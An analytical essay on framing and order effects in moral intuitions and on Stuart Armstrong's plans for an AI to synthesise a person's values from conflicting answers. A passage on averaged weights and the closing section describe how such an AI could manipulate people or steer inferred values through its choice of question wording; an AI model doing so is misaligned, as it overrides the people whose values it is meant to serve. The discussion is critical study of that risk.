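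For the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie admit they do not know whether the wording carries relevant information. They asked people which programme they preferred, then had them describe both programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described its result as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So "200 people will be saved" is some evidence that the speaker favours the sure programme. But most people described the gamble by both its good and bad outcomes, whereas the standard problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Nobody has shown that a speaker who uses "saved" for both programmes is recommending the sure one, and McKenzie and colleagues still considered the question open in 2025.

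### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel has a different objection to treating the two versions of the disease problem as equivalent. He thinks people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the sure programme saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. The gamble saves 200 on average in both, so it would make sense to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

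To test whether the framing effect depends on people reading the number in the sure option as "at least" that many, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the option, and the effect disappeared. But Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports replications in which the effect remained after the word was added. The original problem also includes an instruction to assume that the scientific estimates are exact. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar effects occur with bets, where hardly anyone would read "win $500" as "win at least $500". The "at least" reading may explain some people's answers, but probably not most of the effect.

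Anton Kühberger removed the ambiguity in another way, by describing the sure option in full as saving 200 people and not saving the other 400. The framing effect disappeared in his experiment too. This fits Mandel's explanation, but mentioning both groups also made the description no longer one-sided, so the experiment can't show which change removed the effect.

Others argue that the two sentences differ in meaning even if the numbers are exact. The linguist Bart Geurts notes that "It's good that 200 people will be saved" sounds natural, while "It's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this matters. They seem right, because the sentences draw attention to different people, and a difference in emphasis is not a reason to choose a different programme.

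### When neither option is best

The invariance principle also assumes that one option is best. In the disease problem, a person could coherently care only about the expected number of survivors, which is 200 under both programmes, since a one-third chance of saving 600 people gives an expected 200. That person can choose either programme under either wording without making a mistake.

Exact ties like this are rare outside experiments, but McKenzie and colleagues argue that people often have no preference because their values are imprecise. Suppose someone scores options on two qualities and thinks the first matters between two and three times as much as the second. If w is the weight of the first quality relative to the second, an option that scores 5 on both is worth 5w + 5, and one that scores 4 and 7.5 is worth 4w + 7.5. The first option is better if w is more than 2.5 and worse if w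 is less. The person has no exact value of w in mind, only a range that includes 2.5, so their values do not rank the two options.

Having no preference is different from finding the options equally good. If two options were equal, a tiny improvement to one would make it better. But if the second option's score rises from 7.5 to 7.6, which option is better still depends on whether w is above or below 2.6, so the person still has no preference. They could choose one option under one description and the other option under a different description, and neither choice would go against their values.

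A person's values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. His answer depended on whether he thought about his duty to society or his duty as a son. He could consistently accept both duties without having a principle for ranking them.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to look at a choice under more than one frame. A person who used only one description might miss something that another would reveal. Someone facing a real conflict should be able to adopt each perspective, compare them, and reason about both. If the conflict remains unresolved, the person may favour different options under the two frames while knowing that both describe the same act.

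Bermúdez's argument suits the trolley problem better than the disease problem. The bystander who turns the switch saves five people and kills one, and both facts matter morally. But the argument defends people who consider both descriptions. Participants in most framing experiments see only one, and their answers depend on which one they see. Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and doesn't use it to explain simple cases like the disease problem.

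### Do people think they have made a mistake?

Kahneman and Tversky eventually suggested letting the people making the decisions judge whether two descriptions differ enough to justify different choices. They thought most people would want to answer consistently, and reported, without giving figures, that respondents were typically puzzled by their own conflicting answers. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had just shown the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same.

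McKenzie and colleagues report three newer experiments, in which they also presented arguments for and against consistency. In the disease-problem experiment, 71% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 55% in the lives-lost version. Participants rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). Those who had given conflicting answers rated it 1.3, and the others rated it 0.1. The arguments made almost no difference. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test, and people who have just contradicted themselves have a motive to call it reasonable. Still, many people apparently do not regret the inconsistency, so it is hard to say they have broken a rule they accept.

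### Learning from an earlier question

Answers that shift with question order need a separate defence, because the later question has the same wording in both orders. The natural defence is that people can learn something from an earlier case that is relevant to a later one. In the journalists survey, for example, the first question may have made people think of fairness when they reached the second. Reading Push may also make people notice that turning the trolley kills someone too.

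An earlier answer can constrain a later one even when the person had no preference to begin with. Suppose someone can't rank B against A or against A+, a slightly better version of A. It seems permissible to swap A+ for B and later swap B for A. But a person who does both ends up with A when they could have kept A+. To avoid this, they must take the first swap into account when considering the second. McKenzie and colleagues therefore say that rational people with incomplete preferences will sometimes let past choices affect later ones. They think this helps explain coherent arbitrariness, the pattern Ariely and colleagues found in the prices people gave.

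Philosophers who were familiar with trolley problems were affected by order as much as those who were not. This suggests that learning doesn't explain order effects, because people who already knew the earlier case would then be expected to show smaller ones. Perhaps the earlier case reminded them of something they already knew, but if they needed reminding that turning the trolley kills someone, they had not thought very carefully about it the first time.

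People who have considered both cases should also reach similar general conclusions whichever case they saw first, because they end up with the same information. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Order affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment but not in their 2015 experiment.

In the journalists survey, learning explains why the second answer moved towards the first, but it doesn't justify either answer. Fairness requires the same rule for both countries' reporters, which could mean admitting both or refusing both. People who were asked about American reporters first mostly used fairness to justify admitting communist reporters, while some who were asked about communist reporters first used it to justify keeping American reporters out.

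### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Even if some shifts are reasonable, others probably are not, and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks these are enough to undermine a whole theory of moral knowledge. His target is moral intuitionism, which holds that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. An intuitionist might say, for example, that anyone who understands what torturing a child involves is justified in believing that it is wrong. Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument he gave in 2008, which runs roughly as follows:

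1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make the intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, they are not justified in relying on those intuitions without support from other beliefs.
2. Framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in the circumstances where they occur.
3. Framing effects on moral intuitions occur in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
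5. Therefore, in those circumstances, people's moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

If the conclusion is right, people would have to find reasons for beliefs that intuitionists think need none. The intuitions could still be true, and people might still be able to justify them.

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument, but the premise raises the problem of where the support would come from. If people support one intuition with others, those may also depend on framing. A general principle would itself need support, and philosophers often test principles against their intuitions about cases. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a belief supported by many independent intuitions is safer than one that stands alone, much as several witnesses are better than one. That seems right, provided the same influence hasn't affected all the intuitions.

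Premise 4 matters because, on some theories, unreliability undermines a belief only if the person knows about it or should know about it. Someone who has never heard of framing research might still be justified in trusting an intuition, but anyone who has read about the experiments can't use that excuse.

### How much unreliability is too much?

Demaree-Cotton's main objection is to premise 2. People can trust their eyesight without it being perfect, and similarly, an intuition can be reliable even if it is subject to a framing effect. It is unreliable only if the frame is likely enough to determine the answer. She amends premise 2 accordingly, so premise 3 has to become the claim that framing is likely to determine people's intuitions in many circumstances, which is much harder to show.

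Demaree-Cotton looked at experiments on wording and order to see how often they change people's answers. In one by Haidt and Baron, a man called Nick lies to a buyer about a fault in his car. When people read first about a buyer who was a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concluded that 22% of the answers depended on order and 78% did not. Averaging all the significant effects in this way, she found that 80% of answers did not depend on wording or order. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the chance of error is as high as 45%, and Demaree-Cotton thought that 80% was probably reliable enough.

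Her 80% is only an upper limit, and her comparison also mixes up two quantities, the chance that an answer would change and the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that a moral question has one correct answer, yes or no, and that a share f of people would answer differently under the other frame. Each of those people is right under one frame and wrong under the other. If half of all people see each frame, this group contributes an error rate of f/2. Everyone else gives the same answer under both frames, and they could all be right or all be wrong, so

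f/2 ≤ overall error rate ≤ 1 − f/2.

| Share whose answer depends on the frame | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% |

On this calculation, framing alone would have to determine 90% of answers to guarantee an error rate of 45%, and few if any moral framing experiments suggest an effect that large. This makes Sinnott-Armstrong's task harder than Demaree-Cotton supposed. But the calculation does not show that people are usually right. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that someone can be consistently wrong, so measuring how consistent answers are does not establish how reliable they are.

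Several frames could also affect a judgment at once. If each of three independent influences had a 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five, it would be about 67%. Demaree-Cotton answers this objection by saying that nobody knew how different frames combine. Their effects may well overlap, since a person with no firm view of a case could be sensitive to both its wording and its position. The combined chance would then be lower.

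The philosopher Joshua May also defends moral beliefs by arguing that framing affects only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), a commentary that Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, disputes his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if they were correct. May's description fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Positive or negative wording probably has a fairly small effect outside the disease problem, but answering Push first has a much larger effect on answers to Switch.

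How much error people should tolerate also depends on how serious the mistakes are. In their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues, again including Sinnott-Armstrong, note that intuitionists can dismiss a modest error rate when little is at stake, as in many imaginary cases. But moral mistakes in real life can break up friendships and divide societies, so even a lower error rate might require a second source of support. This is reasonable, but it means that experiments alone can't settle the dispute, since people also have to decide how much risk of error is acceptable.

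Demaree-Cotton suggests that some errors might be less worrying because they only make people more cautious. Intuitionists might tolerate more framing effects if these led people to condemn permissible acts but never to approve of wrong ones. This is not very reassuring, because in the trolley problem someone who wrongly refuses to turn the trolley lets five people die.

### From some intuitions to all of them

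Sinnott-Armstrong also treats the experiments as evidence about moral intuitions in general. Demaree-Cotton replies that moral intuitions may be reliable about some cases and unreliable about others, just as people misjudge very distant objects without being bad at seeing. Most of the experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have weak views, and research outside morality suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau is confident, surely rightly, that no change of wording would affect his belief that it is wrong to torture a child deliberately.

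Some dilemmas, such as Push, produce stable answers even when researchers change the question order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong drew the fairly modest conclusion that their experiment, in which the same people saw different frames, strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that people can't tell in advance which of their intuitions are stable, so they should check all of them. Hermann (2017) criticises this inference from a high rate of error among moral beliefs in general to a need to confirm every one. The inference would be sound if people couldn't tell a clear case, such as torturing children, from a difficult one, such as a runaway trolley. In practice they can, although their sense of clarity is not always accurate, since some philosophers wrongly thought their views on trolley cases were stable.

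Sinnott-Armstrong has another argument that depends less on framing. As *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* summarises it, bias, irrelevant influences and disagreement together suggest that many moral beliefs are false. People's own moral beliefs are therefore unjustified unless they have a reason to think those beliefs are reliable. If they do have such a reason, he thinks their beliefs depend on it, and so are not justified on their own.

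Demaree-Cotton answers a version of this point by arguing that evidence of weak framing effects can remove a reason to doubt that turning the trolley is wrong, but gives no reason to believe that it is wrong. Similarly, a shopper who learns that the lighting is normal loses a reason to doubt that a shirt is blue, but her reason for believing it is blue is still the colour she sees. This reply seems right, though it helps intuitionists only if the effects are weak.

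Intuitionists could also rely on intuitions about which considerations matter instead of verdicts about what to do. People may disagree about whether to push the man, but nearly everyone feels that his death counts against pushing him. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case were morally relevant. This result helps intuitionists, but many participants did not share the intuitions that intuitionists consider obvious. People can also know that a death counts against an act without knowing how much it counts.

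### Stable verdicts can still have unstable strengths

Andow thinks framing would be a problem for moral philosophy even if it never changed a verdict, because it also changes how strongly people hold their views. He imagines two people, John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane is the other way round. They would give the same yes-or-no answers but would probably design very different benefits systems.

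A temporary shift in how strong a claim seems can also have lasting effects. Suppose a student always attends a class on climate change right after one on reproductive ethics, and this makes the claims of future generations seem weaker. The student might dismiss an argument in class that would otherwise have seemed persuasive, and so never write about it.

In the five-case trolley experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, one case involved opening a trapdoor. Its average rating on the six-point scale was 3.24 when people started with the most acceptable case and 2.12 when they started with the least acceptable. Both averages are on the "should not" side of the midpoint, but Demaree-Cotton's figures show that the share of people who opposed opening the trapdoor was 52% in one order and 80% in the other. The experiment therefore shows that framing can change ratings a lot, but it is not a clear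 example of framing changing the strength of people's verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves.

Andow also does not accept that framing has no effect on strong intuitions. Strongly held verdicts reverse less often, but this would happen even if framing shifted every intuition by the same amount, because a strong intuition must shift further to cross the midpoint.

Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by ignoring how strong their intuitions are and using only the verdicts, if the verdicts are stable enough. But when two intuitions conflict, their strength is often the main basis for choosing between them, and without it John and Jane would have no way to say why they disagree. Andow suggests settling such conflicts by surveying people to see which intuition more of them share, or by looking for a reason to discount one of the intuitions. He also doubts that philosophers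 could fully ignore strength, since they may weigh intuitions by it without noticing.

### False, unjustified or unsettled?

A framing effect could mean that a person's answer is false, that they are not justified in believing it, or that they had no settled answer to report. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

A shift between framings shows that an answer is false only if the two descriptions are equivalent and the question has a correct answer. Even then, it doesn't show which answer is false. If a person approves of turning the trolley after reading "save" and disapproves after reading "kill", nothing in the experiment favours either verdict, so choosing between them takes a moral argument. Some philosophers deny that moral judgments can be true or false. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that they can call a judgment unacceptable instead, but they would still have to work out which judgment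 is unacceptable.

An unjustified answer may still be true, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. A person might be right to approve of turning the trolley but hold that view only because the question mentioned saving people. The framing evidence supports calling an answer unjustified when an irrelevant change would probably have reversed it and the person has no other reason for it. This applies much better to answers about Switch after a series of similar cases than to answers about Push, and hardly at all to answers about the torture of children.

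If the person had no settled answer, neither response misreports what they think. One way to test for this is to improve one option slightly and see whether the frame still determines the choice. If it does, the options were not exactly tied. Another is to show the person both versions and ask whether they want to withdraw an answer. Someone who withdraws one has found a mistake by their own standards. Someone who understands both versions and stands by both answers may have values that do not decide the case, although a stubborn person would respond in much the same way.

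A person can also lack a settled view on a question that has a correct answer. The right amount for a student to pay for a cordless keyboard may depend only on the student's own tastes and budget. But if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, a person with no fixed opinion about turning the trolley could still give a wrong answer on Monday and a right one on Thursday.

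## Can values be built from answers that conflict?

If people construct their preferences while answering, no true answer underlies the conflicting ones, so a value built from those answers may be arbitrary. Two researchers could combine the same answers in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about what a person values, and no fact about that person would show which researcher was wrong.

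Armstrong accepts this view and describes his aim as synthesising a person's values, not discovering them. When a reader pointed out that an AI using his method would have no real preferences to check its results against, he replied that this was one reason he had chosen the word "synthesising".

### Weighting and adding

Armstrong made an early attempt at such a synthesis in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). An AI considers statements that a person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement a weight w from 0 to 100 for how strongly the person holds it, and a number e from −1 to 1 for how far the statement approves or disapproves of some goal. If r is how far an outcome achieves the goal, the outcome's score is

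score = Σ w × e × r.

Suppose that someone's love of bacon has a weight of 40 and their wish to be slim has a weight of 60, and that each statement fully endorses its own goal. Always eating bacon scores 40 and never eating it scores 60. If eating it occasionally gives 70% of the pleasure and preserves 80% of the slimness, it scores 28 + 48 = 76, which is higher than either. This is why Armstrong doesn't think contradictions make the method unworkable. In a fuller plan published in 2019, he gives the example of an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play violent online games. But some choices don't allow a compromise, such as the trolley problem, where the bystander has to either turn the switch or leave it alone.

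The 2019 plan would turn a person's preferences into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a single number. The AI would do most of the inferring, but its designers would have to supply the assumptions and the method of combining the preferences, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI would group similar preferences, put them on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.

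Armstrong would give less weight to answers about extreme cases, even when the person feels certain of them. His example is the question of what people should do if plants were conscious. People normally think of plants as lacking feeling, so someone who imagines a conscious plant may no longer be imagining a plant in the usual sense.

Armstrong returned to the subject of concepts that break down in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. When physicists found that the speed of light is the same however fast the observer is moving, some of Newton's concepts stopped working, and Armstrong thinks there was really only one way to repair them. He says other concepts can be repaired in several ways. If "plant" is one of these, people's answers about conscious plants may depend on which repaired version of the concept the question suggests.

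The lower weight stops strange cases from distorting a person's everyday values, but it doesn't help when answers to the same strange case conflict. If every answer about conscious plants loses 90% of its weight, the relative weights of the answers to a sympathetic wording and an unsympathetic one don't change.

Meta-preferences then adjust the weights. If someone thinks short-term pleasures matter less than they seem to at the time, that view would reduce the weight of bacon. In the 2018 version, a statement such as "I'm not worried about my weight" can reduce the weight of slimness to zero, but it can't turn getting fat into a goal. A meta-preference also doesn't automatically take priority over other preferences. Armstrong thinks a vague wish to live by some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person.

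### The price of a violin

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong imagines an AI asking someone, at many different times and in many different wordings, what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely around an average of about 5.5 (he gives no currency). The obvious way to get a single value from these answers is to average them.

But the answers follow a pattern. The person gives different prices in the morning, around midday and in the evening, and a different price again if the question describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade". Fewer answers come from the evening, so Armstrong suggests giving each one more weight, which would raise the average a little. Or the AI could try to work out whether the morning, midday or evening self best represents the person.

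Armstrong doesn't give the individual prices, but invented ones show how much this matters. Suppose five morning answers average 4, three midday answers average 6 and two evening answers average 8.5.

| How the AI weights the answers | Price |
|---|---|
| Every answer counts equally | 5.5 |
| Every time of day counts equally | 6.2 |
| Only the morning answers count | 4.0 |
| Only the evening answers count | 8.5 |

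Unlike the time of day, the word "handmade" gives the buyer a fact about the violin. Armstrong asks whether the person has a strong and genuine preference for handmade things or just feels a passing warmth towards the word. Someone who cares how things are made would presumably want the better-informed answer to count for more, but few people would want a price to depend on when they heard the question. Both shifts look the same in the data, so the AI would need to know something about the person's meta-preferences to treat them differently.

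Armstrong thinks that in practice the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and "tainted" the later answers. It would have to learn general patterns, such as a tendency to pay more in the evening, from the person's other purchases and use them to correct a single answer about the violin. Armstrong's preference for early answers is itself a choice about how to weight the answers, and a commenter asked why the later ones should be considered tainted, since people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it longer.

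### When the weights decide the verdict

The same problem arises when the answers are moral judgements. Suppose that question version i gets the answer J(i), which is positive if the person favours an act and negative if they oppose it. Each version has a weight w(i), which is zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The combined value is

V = Σ w(i) × J(i).

V is a weighted average of the answers, so it can take any value from the lowest answer to the highest, depending on the weights. Putting all the weight on the version with the highest answer makes V equal to that answer, and gradually moving the weight to the version with the lowest answer takes V through every value in between. If all the answers are positive, V is positive whatever the weights, but if some are positive and others negative, the sign of V depends on the weights.

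Take two versions with invented answers of +0.6 and −0.2. If the first has a weight of w, the second has a weight of 1 − w, and

V = 0.6w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.2.

The verdict is in favour of the act if w is above 0.25 and against it if w is below. For the same answers from the same person, V is +0.2 with equal weights and −0.12 with a weight of 0.1 on the first version.

The tipping point also depends on how strong the answers are. For answers of +a and −b, it is b/(a + b). If the second answer were −0.6 instead of −0.2, the first version would need more than half the weight. Anchors can change the strength of a preference without changing its direction, so a number mentioned beforehand could change the combined verdict without reversing either answer.

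These results do not make every verdict arbitrary. People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree that the first version deserves a weight of at least 0.3, which settles the example. A single odd answer among many has little effect under most reasonable weights. If 99 versions got +0.6 and one got −0.2, the odd one would need more than 75% of the total weight to reverse the verdict. The weights matter most when common and natural ways of asking the question lead to opposite answers of similar strength.

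### Everyday frequency and equal weights

One way to choose the weights is by how often the person would encounter each version in ordinary life. This has some appeal because the result would reflect the person as they usually are. But people encounter some wordings more often because advertisers or politicians repeat them, and this method would count the effects of that repetition as part of the person's values. It also gives no guidance on new issues, which are the reason for asking one-step hypotheticals, because people have no usual way of hearing about something like a living tribe of Neanderthals.

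Armstrong faced this problem in his 2018 proposal. He imagined someone who had never thought about liposuction. They would come to oppose it if the first description they heard began "lazy people can cheat by...", but not if it began "efficient people can optimise by...". His solution was to average the weight of their opposition over possible futures in which they think about the issue without undue influence from the AI.

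Suppose the wish to avoid liposuction would have a weight of 50 after the "lazy" description and 0 after the "efficient" one. If the chance of hearing the "lazy" description is p, the average weight is 50p. The strength of the value therefore depends on which futures are included and how likely each one is, and someone still has to decide both. Armstrong called these definitions vitally important and left them for later work.

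Averaging can also produce a value that the person never holds. Armstrong considers a value whose weight will eventually be either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The AI would sensibly give it a weight of 5, but the person will disagree with that weight in either case. If the person also wants to agree with the AI's account of their values, the AI has a reason to manipulate them until the weight is 5.

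Equal weights avoid estimates of frequency, but they depend on how the researcher counts the versions. In the example with answers of +0.6 and −0.2, equal weights favour the act. If the researcher adds two paraphrases of the second version that also get −0.2, each of the four versions has a weight of 0.25 and V is zero. A third such paraphrase makes V negative. The researcher could group paraphrases and give each group the same weight, but would then have to decide which differences in wording make a new group. With the violin prices, too, counting every answer equally gave a different result from counting every time of day equally.

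More sophisticated rules may not help. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses the similar problem of weighing rival moral theories against each other. One technical proposal is to rescale the theories so that their verdicts have the same variance. Ngo finds such proposals so abstract that he feels almost no moral force in them. The same doubt applies to question weights, because a formula can make the choice systematic without giving the person any reason to accept the result.

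Another option is to give more weight to answers people have thought about longer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend models that treat people as making good use of limited time and attention, and that count careful decisions as better evidence of what they want. Armstrong's focus on first reactions would weight answers the opposite way. Experiments have not shown that a minute or two of reflection reduces framing effects much, so the case for this option depends on longer deliberation.

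### Can meta-preferences fix the weights?

Armstrong prefers to base the weights on the person's own views about how they should judge. Someone may want not to be swayed by emotive language, or may trust their judgement more when they are rested. Suppose the version that was answered +0.6 has neutral wording and a starting weight of 0.2, while the version that was answered −0.2 has emotive wording and a starting weight of 0.8. The combined value is −0.04. If the person's dislike of emotive language halves the second weight, the weights become 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to one-third and two-thirds, and the combined value rises to about +0.07. This seems much less arbitrary than using a researcher's formula, because the person has helped to decide the result.

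But the AI also has to find out what the meta-preferences are, and the wording of its questions could affect the answers. A person might say yes when asked whether they want to stick to their principles despite clever wording, and also say yes when asked whether they want to be open to seeing a case in a new light. The first answer suggests giving less weight to a judgement that changed after the case was redescribed, while the second suggests giving it more.

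There is little direct evidence on how much framing affects meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The closest evidence is on whether the order of trolley cases affects philosophers' principles about killing, but it is mixed, and those principles are not meta-preferences. Framing probably affects meta-preferences too, since most people have probably thought about them less than about lying or killing.

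If meta-preferences depend on wording, the AI needs weights for the different versions of those questions too. It could ask for the person's preferences about their meta-preferences, but those answers might also conflict. A commenter on *Resolving human values completely and adequately* suggested letting each level of values judge only the level below, and seeing where the result settles as more levels are added. The commenter noted that it may never settle, because odd and even numbers of levels could keep giving different results.

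Armstrong's 2019 plan stops the regress with a default method. Each meta-preference can refer only to those below it. The AI combines the highest ones by the default method, uses the result to adjust the next level, and works its way down. The designers choose the default method, so they set the weights at the top. Their choice may have little influence, since the meta-preferences at the top may be weak or may all agree. But the person's meta-preferences can't supply every weight, because the AI needs a way to combine the highest ones before it can use them.

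In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines people using advanced technology to find out what they would have come to value if they had met the same ideas in a different order, for example by reading the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before. They would learn how much their outlook owes to accident, but not necessarily which outlook to keep, since the view from which they judged the alternatives would also have been shaped by the order in which they met ideas.

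The AI-safety researcher Charlie Steiner thinks reliance on meta-preferences is a serious weakness. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he argues that people are unreliable guides to combining their own preferences and often recommend principles that would be disastrous in practice. He also objects that the method repeatedly relies on "amnesiac single-shot modules", since each answer comes from someone who hasn't seen the others. Steiner would rather have the AI build an explicit model of the person and use it to make the values consistent. His criticism is strong, but the designers of such a model would still have to decide how it should treat conflicting answers.

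### Leaving some conflicts unresolved

Armstrong wants a single utility function because he expects it to be stable if an AI modifies itself, and easy to apply to new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether one number can represent what people care about. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values that sometimes can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to rank the two, but a weighted sum would rank them anyway.

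They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, trade these off as far as they can in the context, and then decide. If they can't complete the second stage, the model leaves the preference incomplete. One way to represent this is to give an option a range of values instead of a single number. In the earlier example, the AI would record a range from −0.2 to +0.6 and report that the answers are inconclusive.

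Leaving a conflict unresolved is more honest, but the AI may still have to act and need a rule for what to do next. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams considers what people should do when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do. He treats this as a separate problem that needs its own theory, and compares several.

One possible rule is to make a change only if every version of the question supports it. *Why Subagents?* describes such a rule as a committee that must agree unanimously. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee has no preference between the two and keeps whichever it already has. The rule avoids having to weight the versions, but it favours the status quo. In the trolley problem, it would mean letting five people die whenever any version of the question led the person to oppose turning the switch.

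Someone also has to decide which versions of a question count. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a related objection to rules about uncertain beliefs that require every reasonable probability estimate to agree, which is that arbitrarily including or excluding one extreme estimate can change the verdict completely. Similarly, if all versions of a question had to agree, one peculiar wording could block a change that a hundred others supported. In a weighted sum, that wording would usually make only a small difference.

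By contrast, *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a definite judgement is too arbitrary when the available information gives no reason to weigh conflicting considerations one way rather than another. That argument is also about beliefs, but it applies fairly well to question weights. The best approach probably depends on the choice. If the AI can wait or ask for more guidance with little downside, it has good reason to leave a conflict open. If waiting is harmful, it has to use some rule, and a weighted sum at least makes the trade-off visible.

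### Does the result only need to be adequate?

In a comment on the 2018 proposal, the AI-safety researcher Kaj Sotala told Armstrong that there are a million ways to formalise human values, and that he couldn't evaluate Armstrong's choices without knowing the reasons for them. Armstrong replied that not all of his choices had deep philosophical justifications. He was aiming for an adequate result, and he expected people's own meta-preferences to provide the justification.

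He calls a result "adequate" if it does not lead to disaster by the person's current values. Any strong value must also have a strong influence on the result, unless the person's other values conflict strongly with it. He thinks more elegant theories tend either to ignore large parts of what people care about or to analyse a tiny part in great detail, as in the many papers on the trolley problem.

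To keep the AI from neglecting one goal to maximise another, he would also replace the sum, for some preferences, with something close to a minimum, so that the score depends mainly on the least satisfied goal. An outcome that satisfies two goals at 0.9 and 0.1 has the same sum as one that satisfies both at 0.5, but a much lower minimum. He adds that a future civilisation could have enormous resources and so could satisfy many different preferences well. This is a good reply to conflicts between goals such as wealth and generosity, but it helps less with a yes-or-no question about whether an act is wrong.

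Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts that an adequate synthesis of preferences would be good enough. If there is one true morality, he argues, an AI that follows people's existing preferences might devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what really matters. He also worries that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong thinks it unlikely that anyone will establish a single true morality, but says he would defer to a compelling case for one. When people have bad meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may well be sensible, but it means Armstrong, not the person, decides when the person's own choice of weights should count.

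Dai also thought the method left much of the hardest philosophy undone. Someone may value conscious happiness without being able to say which physical systems are conscious, and existing machine learning can't infer this from their answers. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but saw it as part of a separate problem of connecting human concepts to the world.

Armstrong's standard works best when every reasonable version of a question gets the same answer. Nearly everyone would reject a future in which an AI killed all humans or left them entirely alone, however the AI worded the question, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Gloor argues in *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined* that beyond some widely accepted principles, several moral views are defensible, and that even a superintelligent adviser would not get experts to agree. If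 he is right, an AI that picks one of the defensible views has not made a mistake, although people who hold another may still object.

The standard is less helpful when framing affects what counts as a disaster. Suppose someone calls factory farming a terrible wrong when it is described one way and a minor fault when it is described another way. A future with ten times as many factory farms is a disaster by the first answer but not the second. The AI can't use the person's current values to decide whether the synthesis is safe until it has decided how to weight the two answers, which is what the synthesis was supposed to do.

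Armstrong acknowledges that his method involves many arbitrary choices. He hopes they won't matter much, because different starting points should all lead to acceptable results. That hope is more plausible if nobody makes the choices with a particular result in mind.

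## Can whoever writes the questions choose the answers?

Armstrong keeps his questions short so that an AI cannot reshape the person it is asking. A critic could object that the AI regains much of that power by choosing how to ask. The objection runs as follows:

1. Short, separate questions limit how far an AI can change a person.
2. The person's answers still depend on the question version.
3. Someone has to choose the versions.
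4. Whoever chooses them therefore has influence over the values built from the answers.

Short questions limit change, since one question can't do what months of conversation might, but even one answer could have lasting effects. A commenter on Armstrong's post about one-step hypotheticals suggested that someone might answer at random about the rights of a Neanderthal tribe, then find reasons for the answer and stick to it to stay consistent. Something like this happened in the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, where the first figure people saw kept affecting their prices for the rest of the session. The limit also applies to each question separately, so an AI that asks about a hundred issues has a hundred chances to push slightly in the same direction.

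Some answers depend on which version of the question people read, and others don't. People's verdicts on Switch change after they read Push, but hardly anyone's view of torturing children would change. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong hopes to use the pattern of conflicts. That pattern would also help a writer who wanted a particular answer, because writers can only exploit shifts they can predict.

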